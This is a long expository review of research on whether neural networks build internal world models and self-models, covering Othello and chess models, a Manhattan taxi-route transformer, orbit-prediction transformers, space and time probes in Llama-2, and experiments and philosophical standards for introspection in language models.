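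The network trained on both ordinary Othello and DelFlank instead selected one game in its early layers. On openings legal in both games, a layer-5 probe recovered the ordinary board with about 99 percent accuracy, but the DelFlank board with only 67 percent. Steering towards DelFlank in layer 2 raised accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77 percent and made the network predict more DelFlank moves, while steering in layer 5 had almost no effect.

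Early commitment is close to what Bayes' rule prescribes here. DelFlank allows so many moves that its games rarely look like ordinary Othello for long. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to still fit both games at move 5, 19 at move 10 and at most one after move 12. An opening that is still ambiguous at that point is almost certainly ordinary Othello, so tracking a second board would hardly ever improve a prediction.

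This is some of the best evidence that a network can keep two hypotheses about a hidden variable and use their relative probability. But the study covers only equal mixtures of two games, with one network size and one random seed. A network that had to distinguish hundreds of games might handle the uncertainty differently.

### The rules as well as the position

A board position is a state, and the rules determine how one state leads to the next. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) asked whether Othello-GPT represents the rules too. They were motivated partly by Vafa, Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. By Cao and colleagues' account, that paper found that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games sometimes accepts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing a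 small fraction of its moves with other legal ones makes most of the resulting games invalid. The version trained on random games has this problem to a lesser degree.

Cao and colleagues studied the version trained on random games. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones, and the three kinds from one another.

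They also built a detector that doesn't need labelled examples. It measures how much the layer-5 activations change from each move to the next, relative to ordinary games, and compares the changes before and after a given move. The changes tended to become smaller after an illegal move. The detector had an AUROC of 0.68, meaning that a random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one 68 percent of the time. The AUROC rose to 0.75 when the detector was applied to the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features.

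This is modest evidence that Othello-GPT represents the rules. Its only task is to predict legal moves, so it must contain some information about legality. The steps may also be shorter just because the input is unlike anything in training. Cao and colleagues leave testing whether changing these activations would cause illegal moves to future work.

The *MetaOthello* experiment provides stronger evidence, because steering changed which rules the network applied while the input stayed the same. But that network was trained on games with different rules, so representing the rules as a variable was useful. In a network trained on only one set of rules, the rules can be built into the parameters and need not appear in the activations.

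### From games to language

The game experiments refute the claim that next-token training can produce only surface statistics. They show that a network can build a detailed representation of something it has never observed and use that representation to make predictions. They also show that probes can easily miss such a representation, as the first linear probes did.

These results are weaker evidence about what large language models do. In Othello, one compact state contains everything relevant to the next move, and every prediction depends on it. Othello-GPT can therefore devote about 128 of its 512 dimensions to the board, two for each square, by Nanda's estimate. A language model has to divide its capacity among many subjects, most of which don't matter to any given text. Nanda expects it to build a world model only where this improves prediction enough to justify the capacity used.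 Even a general chatbot that plays legal chess may use simpler methods than a model of the board, such as finding a piece by looking up its last move.

Researchers also know exactly what to look for in a model trained on a game. Kenneth Li points out in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* that for real language models, we know at most a small fraction of the world model behind the text. Game data is unusually reliable too, since every move in Othello-GPT's training set was legal, while human writing contains errors, lies and fiction.

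The label "mine" refers to whichever player moves next, so a disc changes from "mine" to "yours" at the following token even if nothing happens to it. The label is therefore not a sign of a self-model. Similarly, the chess model's skill vector describes the player whose moves the model is predicting. Neither the label nor the vector represents the network's own uncertainty about the board.

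## Does a language model trained on human text hold a coherent picture of the world?

Ordinary text doesn't describe a single known state, as the record of a board game does, so researchers begin with facts they can look up, such as the coordinates of places and the dates of events. A probe can test whether a language model's activations contain these facts. It is harder to show that the facts fit together into one picture.

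### Maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gathered the names of about 40,000 places around the world. They built similar lists of places in the United States and New York City, and of historical figures, works of entertainment and newspaper headlines. They ran each name or headline through Meta's Llama-2 models and recorded the residual stream at the last token. They then fitted linear probes to predict coordinates for the places and dates for everything else.

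For the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe's R² on new names was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States. It was 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books, and 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died. It fell to 0.36 for New York City, where most entries are obscure. Small neural networks did little better than linear probes, so the information is close to linear.

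A probe could draw this map even if the model encoded only which country each place is in. For example, it could learn one latitude for France and give it to every French place. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would score 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe still placed left-out countries correctly relative to the others, but not in absolute terms. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model encodes location itself, because labels for regions that cross borders could have the same effect.

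To find out whether the model uses the information, they looked for single neurons whose activity tracks it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, one neuron's activity correlated with release dates at 0.77. They gave the model prompts stating that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron's activity at different values. The predicted decade changed in all three cases. This is causal evidence that the model uses the information, though it concerns only one neuron and three works.

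Even when a probe can read a variable from a model's activations, intervening on that variable often fails to change the model's answers. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) fitted probes to six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, at eight points in their training. The probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from the first checkpoint. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, adding the probe's direction to the residual stream changed the answers no more than adding a random direction did. However, Xun's interventions were weak because each edit was made at a single site.

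Straight-line probes may also give an incomplete picture of how a model arranges dates and places. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) examined some of Gurnee and Tegmark's data with a probe that allows for curves, and found curved representations of time and space in Llama 2-7b. These resemble the curves Sarfati and colleagues found for the mean of a distribution.

### What word counts already contain

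Language models also arrange the months of the year in a circle. With the months 30 degrees apart, a model could do calendar arithmetic by rotation. November is at 330 degrees, and moving five months ahead adds 150, for a total of 480. Subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees leaves 120, the position of April.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to simple word counts. They find that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year:

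P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, P(i) and P(j) are their overall frequencies, and C is a function that shrinks with distance. Word embedding models, an older and simpler kind of language model, give each word a vector using only such counts. Karkada and colleagues prove that if the formula holds, these models place month number m at:

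(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …), where θ = 30° × m

The first two coordinates trace the circle, and the later, smaller ones add ripples to it. Historical years form an open curve instead, because years don't repeat. A linear probe can recover the year as a weighted sum of the waves. The same argument extends to maps in two dimensions. The predicted shapes closely match both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models.

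The circle remains even when Karkada and colleagues delete every sentence that mentions two months. The months still differ in how often they occur near seasonal words such as "snow", and there are enough of these words to restore the circle.

These results affect whether the map counts as "learned" under Li and colleagues' definition, which excludes anything an equally simple function could get from the input. Rough geography may well be excluded. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2009 study that found geographical information in word statistics, and a 2012 study that found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Word counts therefore supply a map of whatever place the text describes, real or fictional.

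A network probably adds precision to what word counts provide. According to Gurnee and Tegmark, the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. In their experiment, the probe's fit also improved steadily over the first half of the layers, which suggests that the network computes something that the separate tokens don't provide. For example, one entry is "Iowa's Dallas County", where the token "Dallas" alone would point to Texas. A direct test would be to fit the same probe to word-count vectors for the same 40,000 places.

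### Keeping track of a story

Word counts help much less with facts that change within a text. If Anna puts her keys in a drawer and later moves them to her coat, no count over the training data can show where they are now. Gurnee and Tegmark describe a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, which found that a linear probe could read an entity's changing properties and relations from a language model's activations at different points in the text. This is closer to the Othello result than a map of cities is, because the model must work out the current state from the sequence of events.

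In *LLMs have "mental" models*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) tested whether language models can work out how the parts of a machine combine. They described pulley systems in the code of a drawing program and asked for each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it multiplies the force of a pull. The models gave the exact answer only slightly more often than chance. But their estimates rose with the true values and depended on the numbers of ropes and pulleys, not on irrelevant details such as the height of the ceiling.

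In a second experiment, the models compared a working system with a "fake" one whose parts were not connected. On average, they correctly chose the working system 84 percent of the time. Yet in their explanations, they treated both systems as connected. Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models may have an internal model of the pulleys that they don't use in their explanations. A simpler possibility is that the models chose the working systems because they look more like textbook diagrams. The experiment examined only the models' answers, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

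### The Manhattan taxi test

A model could give many correct answers from fragments of knowledge that contradict one another. In the paper that also tested Othello-GPT, Vafa and colleagues looked for such contradictions in transformers that predict a taxi's next turn. Each training text names a starting point and a destination in Manhattan, then lists the directions of travel, such as north or southwest. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the training data contain only these routes.

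They trained separate models on shortest routes, slightly varied shortest routes and random walks through the streets. On new pairs of places, 96 to 99 percent of the generated routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 percent of the time. A linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection with at least 91 percent accuracy.

Vafa and colleagues argue that such scores can hide a bad model of the world. For example, two players might drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that always picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full, even though it contains no information about the board.

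Their two measures use longer continuations. Two sequences that lead to the same state, here the same intersection with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. If they lead to different states, some continuation should be possible after only one of them, and the Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that such a continuation exists. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above 1 percent.

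The compression measure takes two sequences that lead to the same state. The pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both, and 0 if it accepts any continuation after one but not the other. The distinction measure takes two sequences that lead to different states, and has two parts. Recall is the share of the true distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after the right sequence and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the distinctions drawn by the model that are correct. The table gives the averages, along with the share of routes that stayed valid when a random legal turn replaced about one in ten of the model's choices:

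| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Varied shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

The low distinction score for shortest routes comes partly from the training data. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would reject many continuations that the street map allows. The training data does not explain the low compression score, because two routes that have reached the same place and have the same destination should still have the same continuations.

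The model trained on random walks had a chance to learn every street, so it is the fairer test. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the routes it generated, using an algorithm that assumed real streets wherever possible. The map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. A map reconstructed from true routes with random errors added at the same rate looked much better. The model also produced fewer valid routes when detours became very frequent. When three in four turns were random detours, 74 percent of its routes were valid, falling to 51 percent when the detours were the legal turns to which it gave the lowest probability.

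Vafa and colleagues tried similar measures on language models trained on human text, using puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" describes the same arrangement as "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3", so the same further statements are possible after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information for a full answer, but its score for compression, which measures whether a model treats such equivalent descriptions alike, was 0.21. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. These tests used only the models' answers, so they show that the models judge what is possible inconsistently, but not where inside the models the inconsistency arises.

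### A good map with an unreliable marker

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk taxi model and reached a different conclusion. They found a direction for each intersection. At the best layer, these directions identified 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy on new data.

To test whether the model uses these directions, they changed its encoded position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether its next move would reach the destination from there. This worked in at least one tested situation for 99.3 percent of intersections, which is a lenient standard. To look for the streets, they inserted the direction for one intersection, fed in a legal move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct neighbour for 76.6 percent of streets, and the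 correct neighbour was among the top five for 93.3 percent.

The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, which encodes the direction of the destination. When they set it to a different direction, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the moves stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations. The model's map and its method of navigation are therefore separate parts, and either could fail without the other.

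The failures seem to come from a third part, which tracks the taxi's position on the map. The model has to represent more than 4,500 intersections in 1,600 dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. When the signal for the current position is weak and other activity is strong, the direction for a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model may choose a turn that is impossible at the taxi's actual intersection. Many of these errors do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns are represented by similar directions.

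Vafa and colleagues' map test used trips with a median distance of 32 moves, while training trips started 9 moves from their destination. Beckmann and colleagues found that the position signal is especially weak late in a trip when the destination is still far away. The model made illegal moves on 8.5 percent of trips in this test. In one common kind of failure, removing the interfering activity reduced the probability of an illegal move by 80 percent, which supports their explanation. These errors involve particular wrong intersections more often than others, which may be why the random errors in Vafa and colleagues' control did less damage to the map.

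They also checked the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including 94 that failed the test, the model's activations identified the correct shared intersection after both routes. When they lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away, the average score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the encoded position was still almost always correct. The test is strict even without longer continuations. It samples 30 continuations, so if each had an independent 2 percent chance of failing, only 55 percent of pairs would pass.

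The random-walk model therefore has a good map by Li and colleagues' standard, which requires an internal representation that the network uses. It still fails Vafa and colleagues' standard, which requires the right set of possible routes. The second standard matters to someone relying on the model for directions, as the detours show. But it was a mistake to infer from the bad routes that the model's internal map was bad.

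### Training for coherence

A different training objective might produce more coherence if ordinary training doesn't produce enough. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained models on shortest taxi routes to predict up to eight tokens ahead. Two routes that lead to the same future then tend to get similar internal vectors. But predicting distant tokens can also encourage illegal shortcuts, because the model can predict the outcome correctly without representing the steps in between. To prevent this, they also trained each prediction to match the vector the network produces when it reads the actual intermediate steps.

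The improvements were small. Compression rose from 0.11 to 0.14, and the share of routes that stayed valid despite occasional detours rose from 69 to 73 percent. Distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a related method, which trains the network to predict its own next internal state, produced substantially better maps on the random-walk data.

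### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also applies to falling objects and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's explanation. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on planetary positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

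They then used the inductive bias probe, which, unlike a linear probe, tests how a model generalizes when it learns something new. The researchers invent many small tasks in which the correct answer depends only on the state of the world, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each and compare its predictions for other inputs. Suppose the state is a position on a short line, and one task assigns 1 to the second position and 0 to the fourth. A model that organizes its inputs by position should give the same answer to every sequence of moves that ends at the same position. Across many tasks, it should also tend to give different answers for different positions. The probe scores each tendency separately, with 1 being perfect and 0 uninformative.

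For the orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses and their relative positions and velocities, and the tasks were simple functions of these. The model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, then searched for a short formula that matched its answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search instead produced a formula in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and it produced a different formula for each of four other samples. A simple method given the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

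The same paper tested transformers trained on Othello. They often grouped together different boards that allowed the same next moves, much as the taxi model gives similar directions to intersections with the same legal turns. Training on Othello did not improve the transformer's first score, for treating identical boards alike, which was 0.70 after training and 0.71 without it. But on a new task, deciding which colour has more discs, the trained transformer was 96 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for an untrained network. The model evidently had useful information about the board that the first score didn't detect.

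Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force test to three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt listed a planet's positions, gave the force at 10 of 450 moments without naming it as a force, and asked for the rest. Most predictions were poor. All three models had surely read Newton's law many times, so the difficulty was recognizing that it applied.

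In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the original failure. The orbit model receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and each token starts with a random vector, so the model has to learn which coordinates are close together. Even after training, a linear probe of the token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, so the model had a poor basis for calculating distances, let alone forces.

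Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with plain numbers, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. The model then predicted orbits well, but it encoded the shape of the ellipse better than the force. To get Newton's version, they also had to restrict the model to the two most recent positions. For a small time step Δt, position r and acceleration a, Newtonian motion follows approximately:

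r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) × Δt²

A model given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long path, so it has to compute the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With two positions, probes recovered the force with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse's features with an R² of about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse's features.

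This repair is less complete than it sounds. Rearranging the formula gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of the two input positions and the predicted one. Any model that predicts accurately from two positions must therefore make the force easy to calculate, even if it doesn't represent force separately. Liu and colleagues also kept the sun's mass constant and did not test whether changing the encoded force would change the predictions.

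More surprisingly, the models with longer inputs predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Kepler's description therefore gave better predictions, although it applies only to orbits and doesn't extend to other kinds of motion. By Li and colleagues' definition, a network that uses this compact, accurate description to predict orbits has a world model, though a different one from Newton's.

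### Representations and shortcuts

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell holds large language models to the same high standard as Othello-GPT. She concludes that claims that they have abstract world models are "not yet supported by strong evidence", and suspects that much of their ability comes from very large collections of local rules. She also suggests that people may rely more on abstraction because their memory and processing speed are too limited for so many rules, and that machines might need similar limits to form abstractions. The orbit experiment is a small example, since the model encoded forces accurately only when it no longer had access to the whole path.

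The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask the more basic question of whether language models represent the world at all. They collect five conditions from philosophical theories of representation:

- Internal states carry information about the world.
- Those states affect what the system does.
- Reasoning with them follows patterns familiar from everyday psychology.
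- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They arose through a process of selection, such as evolution or training.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions, and that memorization and shallow shortcuts cannot fully explain the models' behaviour. They are less sure whether the models have beliefs and desires, since this also requires stable dispositions to act. Their evidence for the first condition includes Othello-GPT, and the map in the taxi model would support the second and fourth. The third is harder to establish, because a system is not reasoning consistently if it judges the same seating arrangement differently depending on how it was described.

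As with Othello-GPT, these positions are largely compatible, because a collection of local rules can produce a representation. In a two-part introduction to language models from 2024, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner argue that the models' success challenges old assumptions about neural networks, but that more research on the models' internal mechanisms is needed. The taxi dispute supports their second point.

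### What strong performance can show

The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in any of these experiments. They solve long, unfamiliar problems, so they can't only be retrieving memorized answers. Their success also makes it hard to defend the simplest version of the shortcuts argument, that models fail as soon as a problem is new. The theorem of Richens and colleagues about agents with many goals also counts against both ideas.

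Performance is much weaker evidence about the form this information takes. A large enough collection of local rules could cover many new problems, and the orbit models predicted orbits very well without using Newton's law. Failures are ambiguous too, since the taxi model gave bad routes despite having a good map.

It is also harder to locate a modern model's picture of a situation, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model solving the seating puzzle can list the remaining arrangements and cross them out one by one, so the text holds the state that researchers would probe for in the activations. The leading models have also had extensive training beyond predicting human text, including practice on problems with checkable answers, so their abilities do not clearly show what text prediction alone produces.

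## What would show that a model represents itself as an observer?

The taxi model had a good map of Manhattan, but its signal for the taxi's own position sometimes weakened, and the model then chose impossible turns. An observer in that situation would benefit from knowing that its sense of position had become unreliable. The self-model claim is that a language model represents how uncertain it is and how evidence changes that uncertainty.

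A weather website gives probabilities without representing itself, so uncertain output is not evidence that a model represents itself as an observer. Researchers therefore need stricter standards, and most of those they use come from psychology and philosophy.

### Confidence that can contradict the answer

Psychologists often study confidence by asking people to make a simple choice and then say how sure they are. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares several ways the brain might produce that rating. In the basic task, something moves either left (d = −1) or right (d = +1), with equal probability. The person receives an internal signal x, which equals d plus random error, and answers "right" if x is above zero and "left" otherwise.

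In a first-order system, confidence comes from the signal that produced the answer. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, Bayes' rule gives:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|))

A signal of −0.2 produces the answer "left" with a confidence of 0.60. A signal of zero gives a confidence of 0.5, the lowest possible, because any evidence that favoured "right" would have changed the answer too. A first-order system can be unsure of its choice, but it can't conclude that the other choice was better. People can, and they often notice a mistake almost as soon as they make it.

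A second-order system has another signal, y, for judging the choice. Its error is separate from the error in x, though the two may be correlated. The part of the system that does the judging has access to y and to the choice, but not to x. It infers the direction of movement as follows:

P(d | y, choice) ∝ P(y | d) × P(choice | y, d)

Suppose that x is −0.2 again, so the choice is "left", but y is 1.2. Both errors have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. If we leave out a constant that cancels, the two factors are 0.98 and 0.10 for rightward movement, and 0.09 and 0.45 for leftward movement. Multiplying each pair and rescaling gives "right" a probability of 0.71. The system's confidence in its choice of "left" is therefore only 0.29, which means it has detected that its choice is probably wrong.

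Given y alone, the probability of "left" would be 0.08. Taking the choice into account raises this to 0.29, because the choice carries information about x. Even when y is zero and favours neither direction, confidence in the choice is 0.72, because choices are usually right. Fleming and Daw therefore predict that people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones better after choosing than before. They cite an experiment with anagrams that found this, and *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports a similar improvement in two more experiments.

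However, a system does not need to be second-order to detect an error. Evidence that arrives after a choice may outweigh the evidence behind it. The system then only has to reconsider the question, without evaluating its own performance. Fleming and Daw also describe second-order judgement as equivalent to inferring how well another person has performed. A system could therefore evaluate its own answers without representing them as its own.

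Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to language models in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They treat log-probability confidence, which comes from the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of its own answer, as the first-order signal. If the model always writes the most probable token, no alternative has a higher probability. But with many possible tokens, the chosen token's probability may still be well below 0.5. This signal can therefore indicate that the choice is probably wrong, but not that a particular alternative is better.

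A second-order signal could arise once the answer is complete, because later positions can attend to both the question and the whole answer. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to a person who can't recall a name but recognizes the one they came up with is wrong. They report evidence for such a signal in two open models.

### Four criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) proposes four criteria for deciding whether a model's description of its own state shows introspective awareness. The first is accuracy. Models often fail to meet it, for example when they claim to know something they don't. The second is grounding, which means that the description would have been different if the state had been different. A model that calls itself a transformer is correct, but it may be repeating a phrase it learned in training without examining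 its own state.

The third criterion, internality, requires an internal state to affect the model's description of it through processing inside the network, not through text the model has already written. If researchers steer a model to write obsessively about a topic, it may report the obsession after a few sentences, but it could have inferred this from the text, as any reader could.

The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. If researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it say "love", it may begin with "I am thinking about" because of the question and then write "love" because of the stimulation. The answer is correct and has an internal cause, but the model may have produced it without representing the thought as a thought. Similarly, a nearly flat next-token distribution might lead to hesitant wording even if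 the model doesn't represent that the distribution is flat.

Lindsey plants a concept in a model's activations and asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. If the concept is "love", a stronger tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes". A correct answer therefore suggests an additional step, but the experiments do not directly demonstrate metacognitive representation.

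### A model that estimates its own temperature

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, defend a "lightweight" definition of introspection. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. Their example is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. The model has no direct access to this setting. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before it turns the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.66 at 1.5.

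Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether the model's temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW", explaining that the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". These reports meet the lightweight definition because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer. By contrast, when a later Gemini model described how it had written a poem, it said it had read the poem aloud several times. Comșa and Shanahan regard that account as an imitation of human writers.

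The temperature reports do not meet Lindsey's internality criterion. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare them to the conclusion of a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone used on them while they slept, and correctly decides that they have a fever. They argue that introspection requires privileged access, meaning that a system's way of learning about its own state must be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

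Song and colleagues repeated the temperature experiment with four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature no better than other models given the same prompt and sentence, and accuracy was no better than chance. Newer models might do better, but even a model that could infer its temperature perfectly from the sentence would be using evidence available to any reader.

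An advantage over outsiders can also mislead. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), points out that a model may predict its own outputs better than another model's because the two were trained on different data. A fair comparison therefore needs an outsider that closely resembles the model.

### The smart heating objection

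In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova argues that light standards do not identify introspection at all. The paper also discusses a related definition by Kammerer and Frankish, under which a system introspects if it represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Zakharova imagines a smart heating system whose thermostats monitor each room, exchange readings, adjust the heating and send updates to the owner's phone. The system monitors, regulates and reports its states, but it clearly does not introspect.

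Kammerer and Frankish could reply that a heating system's states are not mental. But their definition doesn't require a system to represent its states as mental, so Zakharova answers that the same mechanism could count as introspection in one system and as mere regulation in another.

This is a serious objection to treating self-monitoring as sufficient for introspection. It is a weaker objection to the self-model claim, which concerns only whether a system represents its own uncertainty. A heating system could have a very simple self-model if it estimated how reliable its temperature estimates were. Zakharova's other requirements for introspection, including a subject that persists over time, raise the separate question of whose states a language model is describing.

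### What makes a representation a belief

A self-model would contain something like beliefs about the system's own state, so the standards for beliefs in general also apply. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly correct on matters the model should know about.
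- Coherence: its probabilities are consistent with one another, and rephrasing a statement makes no difference.
- Uniformity: the same method can read it across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine what to write.

None of these is enough alone. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that could tell true statements from false ones with more than 80 percent accuracy on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence is also too weak, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as a representation of what is true. Use is hard to test because a model's output depends on its aims as well as its beliefs, so an honest model and a deceptive one could use the same belief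 to write opposite things.

To meet these standards, a self-model should give "my answer is right" and "my answer is wrong" probabilities that add up to one. The same representation should also predict errors in both history and arithmetic, because one that works only for history may reflect some feature of history questions.

### Epistemic depth

The fullest account of an observer that represents itself comes from a theory of consciousness that Ruben Laukkonen, Karl Friston and Shamil Chandaria proposed in 2025. In their theory, awareness depends on "epistemic depth". *Awareness of being*, a paper on mindfulness and mind-wandering, describes this as, in part, the degree to which a system "recursively models its own capacity for knowing".

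The theory builds on predictive processing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the view that the brain predicts its sensory input from a model of the world and reduces the errors by revising the model or by acting. How far an error should change the model depends on precision, a measure of reliability equal to one divided by the variance. Suppose an observer expects a temperature of 10 degrees and a thermometer reads 16. If the expectation and the reading are equally precise, the best estimate is 13. The best estimate rises to 14 if the reading is twice as precise as the expectation, and falls to 12 if it is half as precise.

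Epistemic depth extends this to the whole system. A "hyper-model" estimates how precise the system's inferences are and feeds these estimates back to adjust the inferences. A tired person does something similar when they trust their eyesight, memory and judgement less than usual. *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this global model with second-order inference, which in Fleming and Daw's task concerns a single choice.

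Researchers can look for this structure in a language model without accepting that it produces consciousness. But a standard transformer can feed such estimates back only in a limited way. Information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so an estimate formed in a late layer can influence early layers only through the tokens the model writes.

### Five tests

These standards suggest five tests, each aimed at a simpler explanation that the previous ones leave open:

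1. *The uncertainty is decodable.* A probe can read the network's uncertainty from its activations on new questions, and does better than a probe on an untrained network. This rules out a network that stores only its best guess, but the spread of the coin's posterior would pass.
2. *It drives behaviour.* Changing the representation makes the network hedge, decline to answer or seek more evidence when appropriate. This rules out a mere by-product, such as the entropy direction in Pythia-410M, whose removal hardly affected the model's predictions.
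3. *It is separate from the answer signal.* The representation helps to distinguish right answers from wrong ones even when the network gave them the same probability, and it can count against the chosen answer. This rules out purely first-order confidence, but not a general ability to mark anyone's answers.
4. *It tracks this system's state.* The representation follows what this particular network knows, including where that differs from what similar networks know. This rules out a representation of how difficult the question is.
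5. *It predicts the system's own updating.* Before new evidence arrives, the representation indicates how far that evidence will move the network's belief. This rules out a fixed confidence score attached to each answer.

The ability to judge how hard a question is can easily be mistaken for self-knowledge. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and every model gets 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones right. A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones would distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81. The score would work equally well for every model, so it contains no information specific to any one of them.

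A better experiment would teach a network some facts it did not know and check whether its representation of uncertainty changes for those facts alone. Privileged access would be further evidence, but a self-model doesn't require it, because a network could represent its own uncertainty accurately even if an outsider could estimate that uncertainty equally well from the network's behaviour.

Herrmann and Levinstein do not include updating among their four standards. They leave open whether beliefs in language models must change coherently over time, partly because researchers did not yet have good methods for measuring such changes. A test of updating would measure how much a new observation changes a prediction. In the earlier coin example, the predicted probability of heads was 2/3 after 4 tosses and also after 58, but one more head raises it to 0.71 in the first case and only to 0.67 in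 the second. The weight of the belief, meaning the number of new observations it is worth, is 6 in the first case and 60 in the second.

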